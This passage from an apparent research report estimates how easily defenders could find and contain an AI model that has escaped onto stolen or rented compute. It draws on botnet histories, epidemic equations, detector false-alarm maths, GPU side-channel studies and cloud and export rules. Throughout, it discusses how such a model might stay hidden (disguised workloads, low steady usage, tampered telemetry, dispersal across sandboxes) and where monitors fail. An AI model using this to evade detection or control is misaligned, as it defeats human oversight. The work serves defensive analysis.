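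The calculation assumes that a server missed by one search is no harder for the other to find. That is rarely true, because a quiet server is hard for any search to find, so the real total is probably above 100. The searchers in both cases would also have to recognise what they had found.

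## What do botnets show about size and survival?

Researchers have tracked some botnets for years and counted their devices, in some cases hourly. These counts are the best available evidence on whether larger operations get caught sooner. Based on them, how soon a botnet is caught seems to depend more on what its devices do than on how many it has.

### Two loud botnets

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and took over security cameras, video recorders and home routers, at first by trying common default passwords. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices overwhelm a website with traffic until it stops working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it for seven months. Mirai had 11,000 devices within ten minutes, 64,500 within 20 hours, and between 200,000 and 300,000 in September. It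 briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By the end of February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000.

The first reports of Mirai appeared 30 days after it started. In mid-September 2016, huge attacks on the hosting company OVH and the security news site Krebs on Security brought it wide press coverage. The author's name was public by January 2017, less than six months after the first infection. But the source code was also public by then, and the study found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, so catching one operator could not end Mirai.

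Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes from Anthropic's small-device study, had a similar history. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), it infected millions of devices almost overnight and launched record-breaking DDoS attacks. Court documents cited by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) allege that Kimwolf issued more than 25,000 attack commands, which works out to well over 100 a day. American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three similar botnets in March 2026 (Krebs on Security, 2026). Krebs on Security had named the alleged operator in February, and Canadian police arrested him in May, after about six months of attacks.

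### Botnets that kept quiet

BADBOX 2.0 grew larger than either of these while its victims' televisions kept working. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the total at over 10 million devices. The malware came preinstalled on cheap Android TV boxes. The operators used the boxes for advertising fraud, loading hidden adverts so that advertisers paid for views nobody saw. They also sold access to the victims' internet connections, which let other criminals make their traffic look like it came from an ordinary home.

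Companies that look for fake advertising traffic helped discover BADBOX 2.0. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) describes how the company began blocking the fraud in 2024, saw the operators change tactics, and blocked them again until they gave up on adverts. Even so, the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind the botnet in January 2026. Krebs on Security reported that a lead had come from Kimwolf's operators, who were less discreet than BADBOX's and shared a screenshot suggesting that they had got into BADBOX's control panel.

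In another case, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accuses the manufacturer, the Chinese company Videostrong, of deliberately building and running a backdoor. Investigators found it on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Synthient, a startup that tracks such networks, had worked with Hollywood's trade association to buy popular boxes and take them apart. This is a slow way to find malware, but it can work even when the device does nothing suspicious.

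Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, kept its network much smaller. According to the security company Avertium, it used hundreds of home and small-office routers across the United States and blended in with their normal activity. The routers made the group's connections to American infrastructure look like domestic traffic. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023. That December, the network company Lumen described the router botnet and traced it back to at least February 2022, so it had lasted nearly two years.

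Sality, a botnet of Windows computers, lasted from 2003 until August 2026. Its infected machines passed instructions to each other, so it did not need a central server. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that its main program stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over eight years, or about $19,000 a year. That was enough for one criminal to live on frugally, but probably too little to make Sality anyone's top priority. Officials still had not named the operator when they dismantled the botnet (Kapko, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, 2026).

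| Botnet | Devices | How long it lasted | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 200,000 to 300,000, briefly 600,000 | Seven months and counting when the study ended | Researchers within 30 days, then the targets of its attacks |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million | About six months of attacks before an arrest | Targets of its attacks and network operators |
| Conficker | Millions early on, nearly 1 million six years later | At least six years | Security researchers, as it spread |
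| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | At least a year | HUMAN Security, Google and others, through fake advertising views |
| XCPE | At least 1.3 million | Unclear | Google, Synthient and others, partly by examining boxes |
| Volt Typhoon's routers | Hundreds | Nearly two years before the clean-up | Lumen, through network traffic |
| Sality | Up to 1 million | 23 years | Researchers, in its first year |

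The table does not show that bigger botnets die sooner. BADBOX 2.0 had about five times as many devices as Kimwolf but attracted less attention, because its fake adverts each cost somebody a fraction of a cent, while the victims of Kimwolf's DDoS attacks complained at once.

Where operators live also affects whether they are arrested. HUMAN Security says that BADBOX's operators live in countries without extradition treaties, whereas Kimwolf's alleged operator lived in Ottawa. An equally noisy operator elsewhere might still be free. An escaped model would have no home country and could not be arrested, so the quick arrests of noisy botnet operators are weak evidence of how long its copies would last.

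The quiet botnets all had to use their devices for something, and that use usually gave investigators a lead. In one week of June 2026, Google (2026) saw 316 groups of attackers using devices that it linked to NetNut, a service that sells access to home internet connections. Each of those customers could lead investigators back to the network. An escaped model that used the processors itself would not need customers, so defenders might not get this kind of lead.

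Investigators can sometimes uncover a botnet from a very small clue. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a few logins. With a customer's permission, the investigators examined one infected device from Zyxel, a network equipment company, and eventually reached working files that the operator had left exposed. Such an investigation requires someone to keep login records and investigate a few odd ones.

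### How researchers count infected devices

Some organisations hold large blocks of internet addresses that no computer uses. People have little reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic to them comes from machines scanning at random for victims. Antonakakis and colleagues used a block of 4.7 million addresses, roughly one in 900 of all IPv4 addresses. A device that tries five random addresses a second would hit the block after about three minutes on average.

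Mirai's scans also had a peculiar numerical pattern. The researchers expected about 86 scanning messages to match it by chance and recorded 116 billion.

This method works very well, but only for machines that scan at random. A TV box that leaves the factory with malware on it doesn't need to search for victims, so a botnet like BADBOX 2.0 can reach millions of homes without sending anything to the empty addresses.

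Decoy machines like Symantec's record what intruders try to install. In just under four months, the Mirai team's decoys logged 80,000 connection attempts and collected 151 different programs, 141 of them versions of Mirai. Decoys help researchers learn what malware does, but they are a poor way to count it. They also attract only intruders looking for the kind of machine they imitate, so a fake security camera would not attract a model that needs a gaming computer.

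Researchers can also capture the domains, or web addresses, from which infected machines take orders. Computers infected with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, tried 250 new domains a day, and the operators needed to register only one to regain contact. Defenders worked out the list in advance, took over the domains and recorded the machines that made contact. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) explains that these records miss machines behind some firewalls, and that whole weeks of data are unreliable because the recording servers were down.

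Records of domain lookups can also provide an early warning. One of the largest Mirai groups launched its first recorded attack on 26 October 2016, but machines had been looking up one of its domains since 1 August, 86 days earlier. The researchers could only recognise those lookups after they had found the domain inside the malware.

Counting internet addresses is a poor way to count infected devices, whichever method is used. Many German providers changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months, so an infected German computer might be counted seven times in a week. Scans recorded in the Mirai study came from 55.4 million addresses, about 92 for every device at the botnet's peak. When many homes share one address, the count is too low instead, which is why Asghari and colleagues left India out. They counted addresses per hour, which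 underestimates the total but allows comparisons between countries and over time.

Published figures for the size of the Sality botnet differ by a factor of more than 700, but they measure different things and could all be right. Kapko reports 11 million infected devices. According to the Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), the 11 million are addresses seen over the years, and the operator controlled at most about a million machines at a time. CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 at the end.

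Counts of hidden botnets can be too low as well. In March 2025, HUMAN Security estimated that BADBOX 2.0 had about a million devices, a tenth of the figure Google gave four months later. Some of the difference may be growth, but it seems more likely that the first investigators saw only part of the network. Synthient's founder calls the figure of 1.3 million for XCPE "highly conservative". Google says sizing this sort of network is "extremely challenging", partly because operators resell each other's devices under different brand names. Adding up the brands would therefore count some homes several times.

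### Conficker outlived its discovery

Nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm six years after it appeared, even though defenders did almost everything right. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited before it began to spread. Within about three months, companies and researchers had formed a working group that took control of most of its domains, and the worm's operators eventually abandoned it.

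Asghari and colleagues used the captured domains to measure how quickly the botnet shrank in 62 countries. The number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a botnet of a million machines would take almost 15 years to shrink to a thousand.

Several countries had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected computers through their internet providers, but the researchers found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster. Some providers may have thought a worm without an operator was not worth the expense. Two North American providers contacted their customers, but some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

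Most of the machines that stayed infected were ones nobody looked after. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so owners of infected computers were less likely than other people to upgrade. Infections also peaked much higher in countries where more people used unlicensed software, probably because those users often turn off automatic updates.

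Computers infected with Conficker were open to other intruders too. About 15% of the addresses in a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison. An old infection that seems harmless is therefore a good sign of where to look for a new one.

Volt Typhoon's botnet shows that an official clean-up may not last. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware from American routers and blocked their contact with the control servers. Most of the routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Restarting a router undid the FBI's block and left it open to infection again. Lumen saw the operators try to retake routers almost at once. In November 2024, another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that they were rebuilding the botnet on the same kind of outdated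 equipment.

### How fast would defenders have to be?

Researchers often model a worm with an equation borrowed from the study of infectious diseases:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here *I* is the number of infected machines and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, including those already infected. The spread rate β is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per day when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. Defenders clean infected machines at the removal rate γ. The term (1 − *I*/*N*) is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean, so the worm spreads more slowly as fewer clean machines remain.

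At the start *I* is tiny compared with *N*, so that share is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

The number of infected machines grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if γ is larger.

These rates are easier to compare as times. Spread alone would double the infections in (ln 2)/β days, and removal alone would halve them in (ln 2)/γ days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. An early outbreak therefore shrinks only if γ is larger than β, which means that removal by defenders would, on its own, halve the infections in less time than spread alone would take to double them.

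Take a worm that would double every two days, a plausible reading of the "days" in Anthropic's study. If defenders remove half of the infected machines every day, the outbreak halves every two days, and 10,000 infections are gone in about four weeks. If they need four days to remove half, the outbreak keeps growing and at first doubles every four days. Growth stops when spread and removal balance, which happens at

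I = N(1 − γ/β)

In this example γ is half of β, so half of all vulnerable machines stay infected for as long as nothing else changes.

The published clean-up rates are far too slow to offset the growth of a worm that doubles every two days. At the median rate of decline, Conficker infections halved every 77 weeks, which is about 270 times too slow. Among the best results for Mirai, Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its infected devices in 160 days, halving the number about every 26 days, which is still 13 times too slow.

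These figures show how fast the totals fell after any reinfections. Defenders must have cleaned some machines more than once, so true removal was faster and the comparison is slightly unfair to them. But removal would have had to be many times faster to change the conclusion.

Mirai was harder still to contain at its start. The botnet doubled in size every 75 minutes before anybody was doing much to remove it, so to stop its growth, defenders would have had to clean half of the infected devices every 75 minutes. Growth slowed long before Mirai reached its peak. Going from 11,000 devices to 64,500 took most of a day, or about eight hours per doubling.

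According to the equation, Mirai should hardly have shrunk, since devices caught it much faster than anyone cleaned them. It probably shrank because *N* fell. Internet providers can protect thousands of devices at once by patching their customers' routers or blocking the traffic that infects them. For a worm that scans at random, this also lowers β, because fewer of its attempts find a vulnerable machine. If providers had protected nine in ten of the vulnerable devices, the 75 minutes would have become about twelve and a half hours. Patching is therefore more promising than cleaning machines one at a time. It also stops cleaned machines from catching the worm again, which the FBI's deletion could not do for the routers.

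The equation is unreliable for long forecasts because it assumes that β and γ stay constant, even when defenders start responding partway through. After Synthient published its research on Kimwolf, dozens of companies fixed the weakness the botnet was using, and it broke into much smaller pieces. Asghari and colleagues tried several models of this type and rejected them, partly because different values of β and γ could fit the same data equally well. They instead used a simple growth curve followed by a steady percentage decline.

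The removal rate probably depends on how noisy a botnet is, which would make small operations harder to eliminate. Defenders will react to a botnet that doubles every day and knocks websites offline, but they may hardly react to one that adds a few machines a month. Even a very low spread rate can therefore keep a small botnet going.

### Where the comparison with an AI model fails

Most devices in these botnets could not run a useful AI model. Mirai's cameras and routers typically had well under 1 GB of memory, and the small model in the earlier example needs 13.5 GB for its weights alone. The number of vulnerable machines, *N*, would therefore be far smaller for an escaped model than for Mirai. It is hard to say how much smaller, because nobody seems to have published a comparable long-term count of hijacked gaming computers or GPU servers. People also take better care of expensive hardware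 than of a forgotten Windows XP computer, so clean-up should be faster than for Conficker, although METR's investigator found unmonitored cloud jobs even at Anthropic.

A model would also spread more slowly than Mirai over home connections. Mirai's program was tiny, but uploading a 13.5 GB model at 20 megabits a second takes 90 minutes. That is longer than Mirai's early doubling time, even before installation.

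Defenders captured Conficker's domains, which cut most of the infected machines off from the worm's operators. Asghari and colleagues report that in April 2009 the operators still got fake antivirus software onto some of the machines, and close to a million people bought it. But the operators later abandoned the worm, which is why a million leftover infections were tolerable. Defenders would lose this method, one of their best, against an exfiltrated model, because the model makes its own decisions and a copy that lost contact with the others could keep working. Slow clean-up would matter much more, because each remaining copy might start the spread again.

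The other big difference is that a model could adapt more easily than these botnets. CrowdStrike explains that Sality's operator could not update the way its machines communicated, so they behaved in 2026 as they had 20 years earlier. Every weakness in the design was permanent, and defenders had as long as they liked to study it. Conficker's developers did respond to the working group by increasing the number of domains from 250 to 50,000 a day, but people had to write and release the update.

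A capable model might make such changes itself, and it could also look for new ways into machines that had been safe. Patching would then reduce *N* while the model's discoveries increased it. Something similar happened in November 2016, when humans exploited a new router flaw and roughly doubled the size of the Mirai botnet. It shrank again after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers.

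## How well do automatic detectors pick out quiet misuse?

Computers record far more activity than people could read. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a detector for a network that often logs 250 billion events a day. Conspicuous misuse tends to produce a complaint or a large bill, but when nobody complains, an automatic detector may be the defenders' only chance of finding it. Detectors are good at recognising known patterns, but much worse at picking out something rare and unfamiliar without also flagging a great many innocent users.

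### Known signs and unusual behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides detectors into two families. The first, signature detection, checks for a list of known signs of intrusion, such as a known malicious file or a connection to a mining pool. It is fast and usually accurate, but it misses any intrusion whose signs are not on the list. No model is publicly known to have escaped, so a list of signs of an escaped model would have to come from experiments and guesswork.

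Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a computer or an account and flags departures from it. It can catch new kinds of misuse, but it misses misuse that looks normal. If misuse is already happening while the detector is learning, the detector will treat it as normal. Axelsson also warns that an intruder might gradually train the detector to accept the intruder's activity. Most unusual behaviour is innocent, because people buy new laptops, travel and start new projects.

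Many newer detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary activity. They can recognise variations on a known attack that a fixed list may miss, but they still need those examples.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a cloud company has one million accounts and thieves are misusing ten of them. If its detector catches 99% of misused accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones, it will flag about ten misused accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be misused.

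The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything examined. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of misuse that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001, so 0.98% of alarms are real. Catching every case instead of 99% would hardly change this. Halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in 100,000.

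Axelsson made this argument about a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten entries. Even a detector that caught all 20 of those entries would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

He thought people would soon ignore such a detector. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because the amount of data computers record would grow faster than the number of intrusions.

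### Combining signals

A second detector can remove most of the false alarms if it uses different evidence. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, and the company investigates only accounts that both flag. Of the 1,000 innocent accounts that the first detector flagged, the second will flag about one. Both will flag nearly all the misused accounts, so about 91% of the alarms will be real.

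Even weak signals are useful. Suppose the company adds two that each catch 90% of misuse and wrongly flag 5% of innocent accounts, and it counts an alarm only when all the signals agree. The first cuts the 1,000 false alarms to 50, and the second cuts them to 2.5. About three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real, but the company now misses about two of the ten real cases. Quiet misuse is the most likely to be missed this way, because it may not show up in every signal.

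The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is rare in practice. When a customer starts a new AI project, its processor load, spending and network traffic rise together. If one in ten of the falsely flagged accounts also sets off the second detector for a reason like this, 100 false alarms remain and only 9% of the alarms are real.

*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that CrowdStrike tried on a live system. It looks for people who misuse the company's security products, for example by logging in with a customer's stolen password and switching off the customer's protection. The detector combines five kinds of data, including the user's browser, network address and actions.

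Over five months, investigators reviewed 173 of its alerts and found that 23 (13.3%) were real. Of 1,925 alerts from the older fixed rules, which often relied on a single source, 71 (3.7%) were real. The rules' more serious alerts had missed 19 of the 23 real cases from the first group. The rise from 3.7% to 13.3% is large, but much smaller than the jump from 1% to 91% in the idealised example, probably in part because real signals overlap.

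Drew and colleagues also replayed 28 known cases. The new detector caught 11 of them (39%), and the rules caught one (4%). The new detector missed the other 17 even though its developers had tuned it partly on the same data.

### From the laboratory to real networks

Research papers often report detectors that are almost perfect. *Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) examines why hardly anyone was using such detectors on real networks. One reason it gives is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from huge numbers of both spam and ordinary messages, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity.

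They also thought that researchers had no sound way to test these detectors, since companies rarely share real traffic and simulated traffic differs from it. This criticism has held up well. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated the usual tests on a popular public data set and got the usual near-perfect F1 score, 0.997. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and its maximum is 1.

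The usual method shuffles all the records and sets some aside for the test. But one attack can produce thousands of almost identical records, so records from the same attack end up in both the training data and the test. When Campos kept whole attacks or whole days out of the training data, the best score fell to 0.596, and that detector missed more than half of the attack records.

Some of this drop came from errors in the data. On a version that other researchers had corrected, the best detector scored 0.949 in the stricter test, and 98.9% of its alarms were real. That still doesn't make it ready for use, because attacks make up about 24% of the records in that data set. Campos's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, so if only one record in 100,000 belonged to an attack, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

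The labels used to score a detector can affect its measured accuracy even more than the choice of detector. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined MAGIC, which looks for attacks in records of what programs do on a computer. On one test, 94.4% of MAGIC's alarms were correct according to one published set of labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the same alarms were correct according to another. Much of the difference arises because the two sets label very different amounts of activity as malicious.

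Sommer and Paxson also noted that normal traffic varies enormously, both over time and from one network to another. Campos trained detectors on one data set and tested them on another, made a year later with largely the same attack tools. The best detector missed about a third of the attack records. When the two data sets were swapped, the best detector missed 60%, and almost half of its alarms were false. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a similar sharp drop between two other data sets, though the same method had scored 95% and 99.8% when trained and tested on the same one.

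Detectors can also flag unusual activity without showing whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts real and 49% false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had set them off. CrowdStrike's detector narrows the gap by listing the reasons for each alert, which also helped investigators find and fix causes of false alarms.

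Microsoft's results look much better than Sommer and Paxson might have expected. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for malicious activity other tools have missed. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them to be real.

However, the agent investigates only incidents that other tools have already flagged, so its base rate is far higher than in the cloud company example. If one in 100 accounts were misused instead of one in 100,000, about 91% of the cloud company detector's alarms would be real. Misuse quiet enough to set off no alert would never reach Microsoft's agent. The agent was also least accurate on the first stage of a break-in, when there is little evidence and an attacker using a stolen login can look like an employee logging in on a trip.

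The graded alerts can't show how much the agent missed, because nobody has a list of the missed cases. To estimate this, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, hid the alerts from one stage of each attack and checked whether the agent could find that activity. With a newer model, the agent recovered about two-thirds of it. The sample was small, and all ten incidents were serious attacks with plenty of other evidence.

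Sommer and Paxson's most dated argument is about the consequences of mistakes. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. If a person spends half an hour on each of the cloud company's 1,010 alarms, checking them all takes about 13 working weeks. Microsoft's agent costs a median of $2.04 in AI use per investigation, so checking them all would cost about $2,100.

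Cheaper checks are useful only if they are reliable. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that reviews alerts, which kept 97.1% of the real ones and dismissed 73.4% of the false ones. At those rates, the cloud company would be left with about ten real alarms and 266 false ones. This is a clear improvement, but only about 3.5% of the remaining alarms would be real.

### Can a detector tell what a processor is doing?

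Defenders can instead examine the hardware directly. Different calculations use a processor's power and memory in different ways, and researchers have used this to recognise cryptocurrency mining. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2019 study that did so with counters built into the processor. The 2019 researchers expected that a miner might be able to disguise the work but would earn less by doing so.

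Rahman and Tajdari wanted to know whether a GPU is training an AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) asked a similar question in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* but used an external power probe.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings from the GPU, taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory | Power draw, measured from outside |
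| Data | 1,404 runs on 9 types of GPU | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one GPU, five seconds each |
| Accuracy without disguise | 98.2%, with 3.06% false positives | 97% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | At least 99% on types of GPU left out of training | The 97% is for AI models left out of training |
| Disguises left out of training | 43–87% detected for the hardest ones | At least 99% for three of four, 48–88% for the fourth |

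These results are more convincing than those of most of the network studies, because both teams tested unfamiliar conditions and tried to fool their own detectors. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds. Their detector always recognised a disguise once it was in the training data, so the difficult cases were new disguises, which fits Sommer and Paxson's point about similarity. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule, but they designed it after seeing how the disguise worked.

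Disguise also slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a three-month run would take between four and ten months. This is direct evidence that hiding conflicts with growing, at least for a model that tries to train a successor.

The false-positive rate would still produce many false alarms at a large site. If a site banned model training but 100 of its 100,000 GPUs were doing it, a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would flag 99 of those and about 3,000 others. An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a GPU, but the detector would then miss more of the training.

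The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with them, which may not be true if an intruder controls the machine. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it on the hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements for cases where neither the GPU nor the computer around it can be trusted.

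More fundamentally, both detectors look for training, but an escaped model would probably spend most of its time on inference. They also cannot show whose model is running, and neither can a simple measure of processor load.

The WAVE system gets closer to identifying the model. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. But its measurements make those workloads take 13 to 54 times as long, so nobody could leave it running on a busy server.

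### Slow activity adds up

A thief who takes very little each day may still be detectable over a whole year, even though ordinary fluctuations often hide the extra load on any single day.

Suppose a server's daily electricity use varies randomly by about 5% around a known average, and stolen work adds 1% every day. On any one day, the extra 1% is too small to distinguish from the random variation. After 100 days, the extra use adds up to 100% of a normal day's use, while the random variation adds up to only about 50%, because high and low days partly cancel out. After 400 days, the extra use is 400% and the random variation about 100%.

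The total extra use grows in proportion to the number of days *n*, while the random variation grows in proportion to √*n*, so a steady theft becomes easier to detect over time. After 400 days, the total extra use is four times the typical random variation. Chance alone would produce an excess that large on about one in 30,000 servers with no theft.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, apply this idea continuously. After each new reading, the test updates the odds of misuse according to how much more likely that reading would be with misuse than without it. The calculation is the same as for combining several detectors, except that the signals arrive one after another. The test ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it catches a large theft quickly and a small one later.

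Defenders can also combine evidence from different machines. If the same operation adds 1% to the usage of each of 400 servers, one day of their combined usage provides as much evidence as 400 days of usage from one server. But this requires someone who can see all 400 servers and has a reason to combine their data, so the owner of a single server can't do it.

These calculations overstate how well the test would work on real servers, where normal use changes as customers come and go. If ordinary use rises by 1% for innocent reasons, the test will eventually flag that too. If the theft started before the records did, the average taken as normal already includes it. Deleted logs also make theft harder to detect. If the records in the example go back only 90 days, the extra use is 1.9 times the typical random variation, and about one in 35 servers with no theft would look at least that suspicious.

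### The square-root law

Researchers have proved how much someone can do without being noticed in one field, covert radio communication. In 2013, Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley studied a sender who hides a message in background noise while an observer tries to work out whether anyone is transmitting. They showed that the amount of information the sender can reliably get through grows only with the square root of the time available, so a sender with four times as long can hide only twice as much.

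Much as in the electricity example, a signal of constant strength adds up faster than the noise, so the observer eventually notices it. To stay hidden for longer, the sender has to transmit more weakly throughout. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that the average rate of hidden communication falls towards zero as the time increases, although the total amount sent keeps growing.

If stolen compute followed the same law, a hidden model would fall further and further behind its competitors. A model that could do 10 units of hidden work in 100 days would manage only 20 in 400 days, while an operation working openly at a constant rate would do four times as much in 400 days as in 100.

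But nobody has shown that the law applies to stolen compute. The proof concerns a particular kind of radio noise, and there are exceptions even in communication. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) points to channels that carry information in the timing of messages, where hidden communication at a constant rate is possible. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) still deals only with communication, and it cites later work in which interference from a jammer also makes a constant rate possible.

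A server's owner usually knows much less about normal use than the observer in the proof knows about the noise, which would make hiding easier than the law predicts. Hiding could also be harder, because a language model needs memory for all its weights however little work it does, while a radio sender can make a signal as weak as they like. The law helps illustrate why hiding might limit growth, but defenders can't use it to work out how much compute a model could steal unnoticed.

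### Agents that move between machines

Adding up evidence is harder when an operation does not stay in one place. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes and the system coordinating them kept moving between public services, so each machine held only a small part of the evidence.

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review published the same month, Siddik (2026) looked for research on how well defenders can detect this. He found no independent measurements of what kind of detector would catch a useful share of such agents, or how many false alarms it would raise. Siddik did not search all the literature, so a relevant study could exist, but only 17 of the review's 99 sources were about defence.

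Hugging Face detected the attack within days, but this was a single success against hundreds of noisy agents. Defenders can't use it to estimate how often they would detect a smaller, quieter group, or how many false positives they would get if they copied Hugging Face's approach.

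## What can cloud companies, chip makers and governments see?

When an operation is spread over many machines, only someone who can see all of them can combine the evidence. Cloud companies can do this for their own customers, chip makers know a lot about who buys their processors, and governments can order both to keep records and share them. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed several ways to use this information, and a few are now in force. But almost all of them are meant to detect either a company training a very large model or a Chinese company using American chips, and an escaped model that is only trying to keep running might not fit either description.

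### What a cloud company records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what large AI cloud companies know about the jobs on their machines. Customers must say in advance how many machines they want, what kind, and for how long. While a job runs, the company measures its electricity use, the traffic between machines, and the data going in and out, mostly to keep the equipment working. Some companies also measure how heavily each processor and its memory are used. Cloud companies also hold the customer's name, billing address, card details, network addresses, device identifiers, and the times of each visit.

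They don't normally look at the customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

If an escaped model rented one eight-processor server, the cloud company's records would show a small customer using nearly all of the server's memory, with a fairly steady load and some internet traffic. Thousands of AI startups probably look like this. The records would be much more useful once defenders had found one copy of the model, because the company could then search for other accounts that used the same payment card, device or network address.

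### Customer checks

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out compute to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The checks would apply above a threshold meant to cover developers of the most advanced models and exempt most other customers. A 2024 proposal by Heim and others would give cloud companies a larger role. According to Seferis and Fist, who build on it, the companies would keep records, verify what customers tell them and sometimes enforce the rules themselves.

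The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. Its rule would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It was still only a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its AI reporting requirement. (The identity checks rested on an older order, which Trump had signed himself at the end of his first term.)

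Some narrower checks have since come into force through chip export rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the importer must vet its customers, including anyone who rents the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the exporter must also describe those checks to BIS and list the intended remote users in certain countries.

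Those checks are meant to keep out foreign militaries and companies on American blacklists. An escaped model would not be on a blacklist, so checking its customer name against one would not catch it. Requiring proof of identity is more of an obstacle, since the model would need to use a person's or a company's identity.

### Reporting large training runs

Governments have also tried to identify dangerous models by how much computing went into training them. The 2023 executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

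These duties fall on developers. They help a government learn about a powerful model before any escape. They wouldn't reveal an escape, because copying the weights requires no training, and an escaped model that trained a successor would be very unlikely to report the training.

The thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If that rate held from late 2023 to late 2026, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would now take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 27), which is below even the European threshold.

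### Training split into pieces

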